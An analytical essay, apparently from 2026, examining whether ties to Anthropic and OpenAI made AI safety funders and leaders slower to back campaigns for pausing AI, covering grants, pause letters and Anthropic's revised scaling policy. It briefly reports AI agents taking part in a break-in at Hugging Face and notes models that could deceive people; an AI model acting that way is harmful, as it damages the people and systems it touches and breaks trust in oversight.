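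A simple link between owning shares and keeping quiet can't explain his record. The fund that he mainly finances turned down PauseAI US in 2024, but gave PauseAI Global more than $1 million of his money in 2026, when his stake in Anthropic was worth far more. Excluding matching pledges, that was the fourth-largest sum he gave to any organisation in the round. If he had mainly wanted to protect his shares, his support for these groups should have fallen as the shares rose in value.

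But Tallinn is unusual because he had strong views about AI long before Anthropic existed, so his example is weak evidence about someone who learned about the subject after joining the company. Owning shares could also lead a donor to give campaigners less without stopping his gifts entirely. Only about 4% of what Tallinn gave outright in the 2026 round went to the PauseAI groups, and nobody knows what he would have given them if he had owned no shares.

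His grants also create a new tie to a lab. PauseAI Global now gets a lot of its money from two people who helped to finance Anthropic, and it could lose that money if they turned against it. Both men knew what PauseAI stands for when they funded it, so they are unlikely to object to ordinary attacks on the labs. They might object to a campaign that criticised them for investing.

The way Tallinn's fund combines opinions may help campaigners as much as his own views do. In 2025 he used 12 evaluators in three panels. Each evaluator estimated how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also averaged everyone's opinions. One enthusiastic panel was enough for MIRI, which got $1,561,000 from a panel of three people, only $46,000 from the largest panel, and nothing from the average. Two of the six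 people on the largest panel, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, work for MIRI and presumably didn't assess it, which may have lowered its results from both that panel and the average.

Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund score applications from −5 to +5, and at one point the fund required an average above 2.9. If three managers gave a protest group +5, +5 and −2, the average would be 2.67 and the group would get nothing. A research project that all three scored at +3 would be funded. Groups that call for a halt tend to divide opinion, so they will often lose under this rule even if no manager has any connection to a lab.

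### Other reasons why funders might refuse

American tax law explains some of the refusals. A 501(c)(3) charity can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby freely, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy both chose the second form, and Open Philanthropy mentioned this when it turned the Center down. But PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), so it should be easier to fund than either. The same rules also apply to lobbyists whom the labs like.

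Concern about reputation may have mattered more. Habryka has argued that Moskovitz began to worry more about his public image in 2023 or early 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he thinks projects then had to be obviously unlikely to cause embarrassment, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of joining the podcast on which he said this. Such a standard would exclude a group that protests outside company offices, whichever company it chose.

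Funding limits based on party politics are better documented. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy. He said that the boundaries were fuzzy and that his team recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars available for it. Habryka answered that those donors declined most recommendations, and that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed that figure, particularly for his own team. These limits could hurt a campaign that seeks Republican support for a pause, but they don't explain a refusal to fund a nonpartisan one.

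Neither limit seems to have been absolute by 2026, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly names Moskovitz as a donor to PauseAI Global. He may have changed his mind, or he may be more comfortable when another organisation picks the recipients. Concerns about reputation can also stem from lab ties, because a donor might worry what friends at Anthropic would think of him.

Some funders may have had doubts about PauseAI US itself. Tallinn's fund turned it down in 2024, and Tallinn is unlikely to oppose restricting AI. When PauseAI Global was raising money, it described PauseAI US as a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. A critic replied that donors couldn't judge one without understanding what the other had done, and mentioned widespread discussion of PauseAI US's conduct. This makes Coefficient Giving's refusal weaker evidence of loyalty to Anthropic.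 It doesn't show that the doubts were fair, and the Future of Life Institute later funded PauseAI US.

A sincere belief that campaigns for a pause fail is the explanation hardest to separate from bias. Miotti and colleagues estimate that campaigns would have about a 10% chance of securing an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million, though they say these numbers come mostly from gut feeling. To support their plan, they report that more than 110 British lawmakers have backed their campaign, and that they briefed 18 members of the US Congress in five months with about one member of staff. This is impressive for a small group, but signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for a ban that would slow the economy.

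The replies to ControlAI's plan in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* show why someone with no ties to a lab might refuse to fund it. Several readers thought the estimate was unsupported. One argued that warnings about AI had led people to start OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments could set off a military race in the same way. ControlAI answered that Sam Altman was already an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei already an AI researcher, so both did what their careers would have predicted. It added that democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution once those people understand the danger. The critic replied that politicians compete for power, so they too would be following their usual habits if they raced.

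A grantmaker who accepts the critic's argument has a good reason to refuse ControlAI, but she may find the argument convincing partly because her friends work at Anthropic. Comparing funders who own lab shares with those who don't has not so far shown whether such ties affect funding decisions. Tallinn and Moskovitz have funded PauseAI Global, while the Long-Term Future Fund refused the Center for AI Policy for reasons unrelated to protecting labs.

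### Anthropic's political money

Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action shows that a lab will fund political work, including campaigns for more regulation. According to Transformer, the group backs candidates including Valerie Foushee, a member of Congress, and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. The gift was 13 times what PauseAI Global got from Tallinn and Moskovitz in 2026, and 100 times the Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI US.

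Anthropic could have saved its money or spent it on opposing regulation, so the gift counts in its favour. But it can obey safety rules and still train its next model, which it couldn't do during a pause. Rules might help Anthropic if its rivals found them harder to follow. If lab money pays for campaigns for regulation but not for a pause, politicians will hear much more about rules that Anthropic can accept than about a pause. That could happen even if Anthropic and everyone it funds are sincere. Still, Public First Action might achieve more than a pause campaign would, especially if a pause has little chance of becoming law.

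Anthropic's employees had also donated $401,250 by March 2026 to campaigns supporting Bores, Foushee and two state politicians, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, according to Transformer's analysis of official records. Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, another group worried about superintelligence, would get little of the money Anthropic staff make from their shares.

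No gift from a lab employee to a pause group seems to have become public in the first days after Anthropic's IPO in November 2026. This is weak evidence about what employees want to support, because many of them still can't give away most of their shares. Donor-advised funds can also hide the original donor's name, and ControlAI doesn't publish its donors. Most tax filings for 2027, the first full year after the IPO, will appear in 2028.

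## Did lab ties delay support for a pause?

Before the end of 2022, hardly anyone in the AI safety community, with or without lab ties, argued in public for slowing AI down. Even MIRI, which now wants a halt, spent most of the previous decade on the mathematics of making powerful AI safe.

In December 2022, Katja Grace, the lead researcher at a small group called AI Impacts, published an essay called *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She found it odd that people who thought AI might kill everyone would discuss very ambitious technical projects but rarely considered building AI more slowly. Many of them assumed that nobody could slow it, so she listed technologies that societies had held back, including nuclear power and human cloning. Open Philanthropy, which critics accuse of discouraging the idea of a slowdown, had given money to AI Impacts and so had supported one of the idea's first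 prominent advocates.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and eight days later the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. The signatories wanted every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought this was too little. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. In May the heads of the leading labs signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could sign without changing their plans because the statement contained no request to stop or slow anything.

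That autumn much of the community turned to responsible scaling policies, which let a lab keep developing AI as long as its safeguards kept up with the risks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. The Alignment Research Center called its version of the idea a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

Some campaigners were furious. Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture and Gabriel Alfour, now at ControlAI, complained that safety people promoted these policies much more loudly than their private belief that AI progress ought to stop, and called this lying. They said others had often told them that they were in the minority, and that most people close to Open Philanthropy thought there was an acceptable way to carry on. A reader objected that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't hide her preference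 when asked. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy really wanted a halt, since they might simply disagree with the campaigners.

Leahy and Gabe had singled out Paul Christiano for his silence. Within days, he published his view that a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk if the world could agree on one. Holden Karnofsky published his own view the same week.

### What Karnofsky wrote in October 2023

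In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) responded to people who had asked him to say openly whether he wanted a pause. He began by disclosing his marriage and the financial interest it gave him in Anthropic and OpenAI.

He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general-purpose AI more capable. It would cover training, new algorithms and the hardware for the largest training runs, and it might last decades. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if people developed sufficiently advanced AI soon and roughly as they were doing then.

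Karnofsky did not campaign for this because he thought a campaign might produce only a partial pause. One country might stop while its researchers moved to another. A temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and build more hardware, so that AI would advance suddenly when the ban ended. A badly written law might drive out the most careful developers.

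But he didn't object to every partial pause. He thought an American law that stopped anyone from training models larger than the best existing ones, until scientists could put a limit on the danger, would probably be good. He thought this would be true even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had agreed to it, though he had very little confidence in this judgement. The law he described is close to what the Future of Life Institute's signatories had wanted governments to do in March. But he expected a pause by executive order to do harm, because the next president could easily cancel it.

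Karnofsky put his effort into responsible scaling policies instead of advocating an immediate pause. He thought people who considered the danger remote, manageable, or less important than staying ahead of other countries could accept that some conditions would justify a pause. He thought this agreement would make good regulation easier to get later. He also wrote that somebody should be trying to win an immediate pause, and worried that people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition.

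One reader of *We're Not Ready* found Karnofsky's view of the danger very close to his own and wondered how far the conflicts of interest explained why Karnofsky favoured scaling policies. Another was surprised at how quiet Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy had been since GPT-4.

The essay is probably the best single piece of evidence that lab ties caused delay. It was written by a man whose tie to Anthropic was about as close as anyone's could be. He thought the world ought to pause, but spent his working time on a policy that let Anthropic continue. However, he also gave his strategic reasons at the time, so he could not have fitted them to later events. The essay came seven months after the open letter, and he said he had not believed a few years earlier that the world ought to pause.

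### From the superintelligence statement to the labs' own calls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

The labs began to talk about slowing down in 2026. In June Anthropic published research on AI that helps build its own successors, and said the world needed ways to control the pace of AI development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

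A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the industry must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman agreed the same day and said pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

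The open letter therefore came three and a half years before Amodei's essay. Critics who blame lab ties for this delay are right only if people with ties had real influence over the community, used it to discourage campaigning, and did so because of their ties. It must also be true that without those ties the campaigning would have come sooner or been much larger.

### Influence, and what people did with it

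The claim about influence is the easiest to accept, because Open Philanthropy supplied so much of the field's money. A critic in the 2024 online discussion of Open Philanthropy said that its leaders had steered a lot of talent towards testing models and writing scaling policies because of a bias towards trusting labs. But Open Philanthropy could not stop anyone who didn't need its money, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter without that money.

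The same critic gave the most direct testimony about discouragement, saying Open Philanthropy had tried to "block or restrain" several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. The critic believed Open Philanthropy thought the people involved were too inexperienced and could do damage. The critic accepted that this was a real difficulty, because few people understood both AI and politics, but thought Open Philanthropy had handled it badly. The critic also said the blocking had become less severe over time.

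This is a first-hand claim, but the critic did not name any of the efforts or say who tried to stop them, so nobody else can check it. It might also be right to stop a project run by people with no political experience.

An employee on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, speaking personally, denied that it was defending the status quo. The employee said colleagues had been excited about the May 2023 extinction statement and had spent a lot of time finding more people to sign it before publication. The employee started there in June, apparently a few weeks after the statement came out, so this account may be secondhand.

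The help with signatures is good evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy wanted to keep the danger quiet. It is weaker evidence about a pause, because the statement proposed no policy. The employee was hesitant about a pause because calling for one might put off the experts politicians consult, and because activists sometimes overstated their case, though the public seemed to like the idea. The employee still thought the pause letter had been useful in Europe, where it made politicians readier to listen to more moderate groups.

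The employee also said that people often asked Open Philanthropy for feedback on their plans, and that staff would tell them if an idea seemed counterproductive. The critic and the employee may have been describing some of the same conversations. A frank opinion from the field's biggest funder can end a project even if the person giving it only means to help.

The funder's employee wanted gentler criticism from ControlAI, which had attacked responsible scaling policies as a way for labs to look safe. The employee agreed that the policies were insufficient, but thought ControlAI should have said only that, because harsher attacks could discourage other companies from adopting any policy. This is a sensible reason and need not have anything to do with Anthropic, although following the advice would have spared Anthropic some criticism.

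### The advice that Gabriel Alfour received

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, describes similar advice from a wider group. Before ControlAI began its direct campaign, he writes, many policy experts told it that politicians could not hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Some recommended working on current issues instead. When he tried to raise money, people repeatedly asked why he didn't do something less problematic.

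Alfour uses the "spectre" to mean a habit of finding respectable alternatives to telling politicians the truth. A rich person who worries about AI can invest in Anthropic, a programmer can join a lab's safety team, and a policy expert can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction. He thinks the habit's causes include fear of sounding extreme and the self-interest of people tied to AI companies.

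ControlAI's experience suggests that the advice was at least partly wrong. British lawmakers had backed its campaign by February 2026, and Alfour could also cite two House of Lords debates that January, one about extinction risk and the other about a possible moratorium on superintelligence.

A critic who commented on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* pointed out that only 35 of the supporters sat in the 650-member House of Commons. The critic looked up five of them at random and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about matters such as deepfakes and data centres. Alfour replied that his point was about the experts, who had said that politicians wouldn't listen. His argument is stronger on that point, but the critic was right that a signature doesn't prove that ControlAI's approach works better than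 paying for more testing of models.

ControlAI's success also came after two years of public alarm about AI. The same briefings might have gone badly in 2022, when few politicians had used a chatbot. Alfour doesn't identify the experts or their employers, so readers can't tell whether those with lab ties gave different advice from those without.

### Reasons for waiting that don't depend on ties

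Many people thought a pause was impossible. In 2023 it would have required rival companies, and before long rival countries, to give up a technology worth a fortune, with no agreed way to check that the others had stopped. An organisation with a small staff and few meetings with politicians could reasonably focus on something it might win, such as compulsory testing. But politicians judge what is possible partly by listening to experts. If the experts who want a halt ask only for testing, a halt will look more extreme than it is.

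Others thought a pause would help the least responsible developers while careful ones waited, a point people debated in the discussion under *AI pause will likely backfire*. Another researcher thought the world was "extremely not ready" for very dangerous AI and wanted it to arrive later, but still opposed a pause. This researcher expected that limiting the size of training runs would push companies to look for better methods, which might bring dangerous AI sooner. It is hard to accuse someone who wanted delay of opposing a pause to protect the labs' business.

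It might also have been better to save a pause for later. If progress stops for a year and then partly catches up, powerful AI arrives somewhat later, but people have less time with the most advanced systems before it arrives. Amodei, for example, thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense". The models of that time could not deceive people well or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study during the pause. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

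That argument is coherent but fits badly with what people close to Anthropic said in 2023. In October of that year, Karnofsky wrote that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" by studying the best models, and Jared Kaplan was using the same argument to defend Anthropic's decision to build them. Amodei could answer that those experiments tested general methods, whereas the dangerous behaviour appeared only later. But a pause has uses besides research on models. Karnofsky thought it could take years to make labs secure enough to prevent theft, and labs could have started that work at any time.

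Finally, governments may have needed better evidence. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy has written that his own reasoning has led him to think since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He is less certain overall because he also gives weight to other people's views. He wants those who are more certain to make their case loudly. But he thinks public argument can achieve only so much while AI has automated little of the economy and caused few deaths, and that most practical progress has come from years of work behind the scenes. He ran MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, so a job near the labs didn't cause his alarm or make him hide it.

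The events of 2026 fit this last explanation well. Altman and Amodei had heard the theoretical arguments for a decade, and both began discussing pacing much more urgently after agents broke into a real company. But Anthropic had already raised the subject in June, so the attack can't be the whole reason.

A lab tie might make any of these reasons more convincing to someone, but that is an inference, and the reasons are good enough to persuade people with no ties. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* says there is far too little funding for work towards a ban, but leaves open whether Open Philanthropy opposed a ban or just felt uncomfortable going beyond what was politically respectable.

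### Who moved, and in what order

If lab ties were the main cause of delay, groups without them should have called for a pause much earlier, but they didn't. The Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky both called for a halt in March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, and PauseAI began soon afterwards. The obvious explanation for the long silence before 2022 is that AI was much less impressive then, and almost everyone thought a pause was hopeless.

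ControlAI was also slow to campaign directly on superintelligence. Alfour says it began with short campaigns on an international safety summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes, partly to get its funding started. It had no known lab ties to explain the delay. Alfour might answer that donors with lab ties had made direct work hard to fund. That is possible, but a new campaign group also has to show ordinary donors that it can achieve something.

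Some people with ties to AI labs publicly supported a pause in 2023. Jaan Tallinn signed the March open letter calling for one while he owned shares in Anthropic. Elon Musk signed it while he was setting up xAI, a new lab that could have gained from a pause at OpenAI, so a lab tie can also give someone a reason to want a rival to pause.

Several people with ties to the labs supported slowing down before the labs had made it safe to do so. Waiting until then would have been the clearest sign of capture. Karnofsky published his support for a global pause nearly three years before "Pacing the Frontier". Joe Carlsmith argued for restraint when he left for Anthropic in November 2025. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a survey from February 2026, five months before the lab employees' statement, in which AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance at the top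 of their priorities. But that category covers much more than a pause, and a leader could have chosen it with compulsory testing in mind.

Karnofsky and Carlsmith also illustrate the effect lab ties may have had. Both said plainly that the world should hold back on AI development, and then worked on something else. Organising a campaign that might shut down a friend's company is much harder than stating a view.

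The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are harder to interpret. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives an early count that compares the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's higher share is some evidence that working there does not mainly teach people to oppose a slowdown. But Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, and its staff took little risk by signing because its chief executive had signed too.

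### What the labs mean by pacing

The labs and the campaigners both talk about slowing down, but they want different things.

| Date | Who | What they asked for | Would training stop at once? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Signatories of the pause letter | Six months or more without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Yes, above that level |
| October 2025 | Signatories of the superintelligence statement | A ban on superintelligence until it has public support and scientists agree it is safe | Only work towards superintelligence |
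| July 2026 | Frontier lab employees | American support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | No |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Evaluators inside labs, agreed limits on the pace of progress, and coordination with other governments | No |
| November 2026 | Dario Amodei | A law with five elements, including speed limits on AI that improves itself | No |

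Amodei openly distinguishes pacing AI development from pausing it. In September he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and he wanted to preserve America's lead over China during the process. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

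MIRI explains in *The Problem* why it wants governments to halt AI development. Its president, Nate Soares, called the employees' statement "decent by the standards of 2024", but complained that it was "softpedaling". He thought the signatories had chosen phrases such as "emerging risks" that could mean either a few security failures or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately vague, but thought this was wise because it let more people sign. He also noted that the signatories wanted governments to prepare to slow AI but were not yet calling for a slowdown.

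Proposals for a pause and for regulation have some common ground. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, protesters in 2026 demanded that each lab's chief executive promise to pause if all the others did. This demand falls short of an immediate halt and addresses the labs' complaint that they can't stop alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that America could start with domestic regulation and later extend it to other countries, partly because slower American progress would also slow China. A law that set real limits on the pace of development could delay some models as much as a short pause would.

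The timing of Amodei's September essay has also attracted suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote it. A call to slow down is unlikely to attract investors, though a company that is already ahead may lose little from a limit that also binds its rivals. We can't infer what he believed from either point.

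The labs' position has made some kinds of advocacy much safer for people with ties to them. A nonprofit that relies on Anthropic's shareholders can now campaign for speed limits and agree with the company's chief executive, but it would still oppose him if it campaigned for a halt. The positions such groups take over the next year or two will be informative, especially if they privately see the danger as bleakly as Karnofsky did in 2023.

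### How large the delay probably was

Lab ties probably delayed support for a pause, but not by much. They explain almost none of the silence before 2023, when people without ties were silent too. An effect is more plausible after that, among the people and groups closest to Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Nearly three years passed between the open letter and the survey in which safety leaders put advocacy and policy first. Much of that gap must reflect honest disagreement and a lack of evidence, since people without ties raised the same objections. A reasonable guess is that ties account for a few months to about a year of the gap, and that they made support quieter more than they prevented it. Nobody has measured the delay, and it could be zero.

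The effect on what governments did was probably smaller still. Campaigners argued for a halt from March 2023 onwards, but no major government came close to imposing one. Louder support from Open Philanthropy might have helped them, particularly with politicians who had heard that most experts disagreed with them, but they would still have had to overcome competition between companies and between countries.

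The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people discouraged campaigning *because of* their ties. Critics have good evidence that Open Philanthropy was influential and some testimony that its staff discouraged certain projects. They have no email, grant note or named witness showing that anyone did so to protect a lab. Open Philanthropy's internal assessments of advocacy projects from 2023 and 2024 would be the best place to look, because they should record the staff's concerns at the time.

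## Does the community judge fairly the labs it helped to found?

People who gave a lab money, staff or public support know more than most about what came of it, but they also have the most to lose if their help did harm. Whether it did depends on what would have happened if they had refused, which neither they nor their critics can observe.

### How one guess can decide the verdict

Suppose that early support for a lab did 3 units of good, for instance by paying for safety research, and that the lab's work did 10 units of harm by speeding up a dangerous race. Some of that harm would have happened anyway, because another company would have built similar systems, so the supporters are responsible only for the rest. Their support did more good than harm if the rest is 2 units, but more harm than good if it is 4.

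The verdict changes when the estimate crosses 30%. A supporter whose honest estimate is 20% and a critic whose honest estimate is 40% could agree about every meeting, grant and product launch and still disagree about whether supporting the lab was a mistake. No record can settle that disagreement, which leaves plenty of room for bias. Students randomly assigned to sides in a mock lawsuit interpreted the same file differently depending on their side, and funders have usually had years to become attached to theirs.

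An estimate of the good should also exclude what would have happened anyway. If half of the safety research would have happened at another lab, the supporters did only 1.5 units of good, and even under the 20% estimate they did half a unit more harm than good. So a supporter can turn a loss into a gain, without saying anything false, by excluding what would have happened anyway from the harm but not from the good. A critic can turn a gain into a loss by excluding it only from the good.

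### The 2017 grant in hindsight

Open Philanthropy expected its grant to OpenAI to do good mainly through influence over safety and governance, though it also thought general support for OpenAI was probably good in itself. It doesn't seem to have published a detailed account of how the grant turned out.

In 2024 Stephen Fowler started a long argument on LessWrong about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI was clearly not putting safety first, and that Open Philanthropy should have seen this coming because companies rarely turn down huge profits. He concluded that nobody who helped recommend the grant, including Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, should make decisions about AI safety again. He admitted that he knew nothing about Open Philanthropy's internal workings.

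Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for influence, so OpenAI's later conduct didn't by itself make the grant a mistake. Fowler answered that the influence had achieved little, since the board had failed to get rid of Sam Altman. He also thought the grant had made OpenAI look safer than it was, encouraged people to work there and possibly sped up its research. Shlegeris pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, people betting on the outcome thought he might well not return. If he hadn't, Fowler would presumably have judged the grant more favorably.

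That is a good warning against judging a decision by how it turned out. But it assumes that the grant helped secure Helen Toner's seat in 2021 as well as Karnofsky's in 2017. Another reader thought that $30 million for a board seat at what became the leading AI company still looked defensible, and that the real mistake was losing the seat.

Fowler's worry about speed is easier to quantify. He found that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its total spending, so the total must have been about $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was nearly a third of that, but if other donors would have replaced 90% of the money, the grant added only about 3% to OpenAI's budget. Fowler didn't estimate how much they would have replaced, so his figure can't show that the grant mattered.

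The grant's defenders have a similar gap in their evidence. One reader said that judging the grant would require knowing what Karnofsky did on the board and what OpenAI would have done without him. Board meetings are private, so outsiders know neither. Karnofsky knows the first and could say more about it, as far as his duties to OpenAI allow. Until he does, the claim that the grant bought useful influence rests largely on trust in the people who made the grant.

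### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race?

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, argues that Anthropic's founders acted as "moderate accelerationists", people who say they put safety first but make AI advance faster. Much of his evidence comes from their time at OpenAI. Dario Amodei helped lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Four of Anthropic's seven future founders co-wrote a 2020 paper showing how models improve with more data, computing power and size. Amodei and Christiano also worked on a way of training AI systems with people's judgements of their behaviour, which later made language models useful enough to sell.

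Ellen answers three of the reasons people gave at the time. One was that somebody else would have done it anyway. He replies that Google had invented the underlying technology but held back. Even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research couldn't persuade executives to invest much more until ChatGPT came out. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

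Another reason was that careful people should build the most capable models first, so that they would have time to make the models safe before release. Ellen answers that OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 quickly anyway, and that customers and regulators would have made any company do much of the same safety work.

The last reason was that developers should use the available chips now, because a stock of unused computing power could cause a sudden and more dangerous jump later. Ellen objects that anyone who wants to race can make this argument, and that Altman later sought enormous investment in new chip factories.

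His account of the history makes it hard to believe that ChatGPT would have arrived when it did without these people. But when he assesses their safety work, he considers what would have happened anyway, and he is much less willing to let that consideration excuse the harm. He also gives their technical safety research almost no weight, partly because he thinks nobody can keep very advanced AI under control, so he leaves out its details. This sets the good in the sum above close to zero, so even a small harm makes his verdict negative. A reader who thinks control is possible could accept his history and reject his conclusion.

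Most of that history also happened before Anthropic existed. It counts against the founders, but much less against the people who funded Anthropic in 2021, when OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3.

An Anthropic employee who joined that year called the essay one-sided and many of its factual claims wrong, but said that a detailed reply would take too much time. The employee's strong disagreement may be sincere, but it rested partly on information that isn't public, so readers have little way to assess it. Another commenter argued, in terms readers can assess, that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, the main effect is that people who don't worry will build it, and the delay may be too short to make up for that.

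### Jaan Tallinn's defence of his investment

Tallinn replied to Ellen in person. He said people often ask why he invests in AI if it worries him, and he accepted that this is a fair criticism from one point of view. He had in mind functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. A single cautious investor's refusal changes very little because somebody else will put up the money, but if all cautious investors and engineers refused, a company like Anthropic might find it much harder to start.

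Even so, Tallinn defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He said that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that Anthropic would otherwise have taken it from ordinary venture capitalists. His donations depend on his wealth, and he thinks the world needs them most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should do well. He had hesitated before investing, partly because doing so would signal approval, and had talked it over with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. A world in which he refused doesn't look obviously better to him, though he added that the difference might still show up.

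Tallinn was much more open about his doubts than most people are about decisions that made them richer. He is probably right that Anthropic could have found the money elsewhere. But he also thought that its founders had wanted to keep venture capitalists' desire for profit out of their early plans. If so, he gave them something other investors would not have. That could be a benefit, because it let them start more cautiously, or a harm, because some of them might not have started on any other terms. But he can't consistently call his money completely replaceable and also take credit for how it differed from other investors' money.

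Wei Dai, another longtime participant in the LessWrong discussions, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval or take part in something he thought increased the danger from AI. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. His refusal doesn't prove that Tallinn was wrong to invest, and it has left Dai with far less money to give away.

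Ellen suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about an AI company before he invests in it. Engineers could then read them before taking a job there, and anyone could later compare his concerns with what happened.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The revision is a good test of whether insiders can judge their own work, because both versions are public. Williams and Freund explain that the first version of the responsible scaling policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global disaster. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

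Anthropic used to start from strict requirements for future models and relax them if its rivals were lax. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker requirements and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept the protections that were already in place.

Holden Karnofsky led the revision and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He argues that the old policy would soon have required the impossible. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, their models would be capable enough to need protection from theft by foreign governments. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause.

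Karnofsky didn't think a pause by Anthropic alone would necessarily help, because he expected a long period in which nobody could prove the models either safe or dangerous. Anthropic had already faced similar uncertainty. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the company paused in such conditions, Karnofsky wrote, people would think it was crying wolf, and its rivals would find it easier to hire staff and raise money.

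He also described how the old policy affected Anthropic's assessments. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he is a senior insider clearly describing the conditions that produce motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want.

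Karnofsky's solution was to remove the penalty for an unwelcome finding. Anthropic could also have let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The new policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Karnofsky admits that the requirement should ideally start sooner. He says one reason it doesn't is that the team spent its limited time on other things.

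### Does his argument depend on his position?

Karnofsky was judging a policy he had led, at a company whose president is his wife. He had also helped METR develop the original idea in 2023. His essay on pausing from that year mentioned his marriage. The 2026 post doesn't, though it explains his job at Anthropic and his part in the revision. Most of his readers probably knew about the marriage, but he should have disclosed it again.

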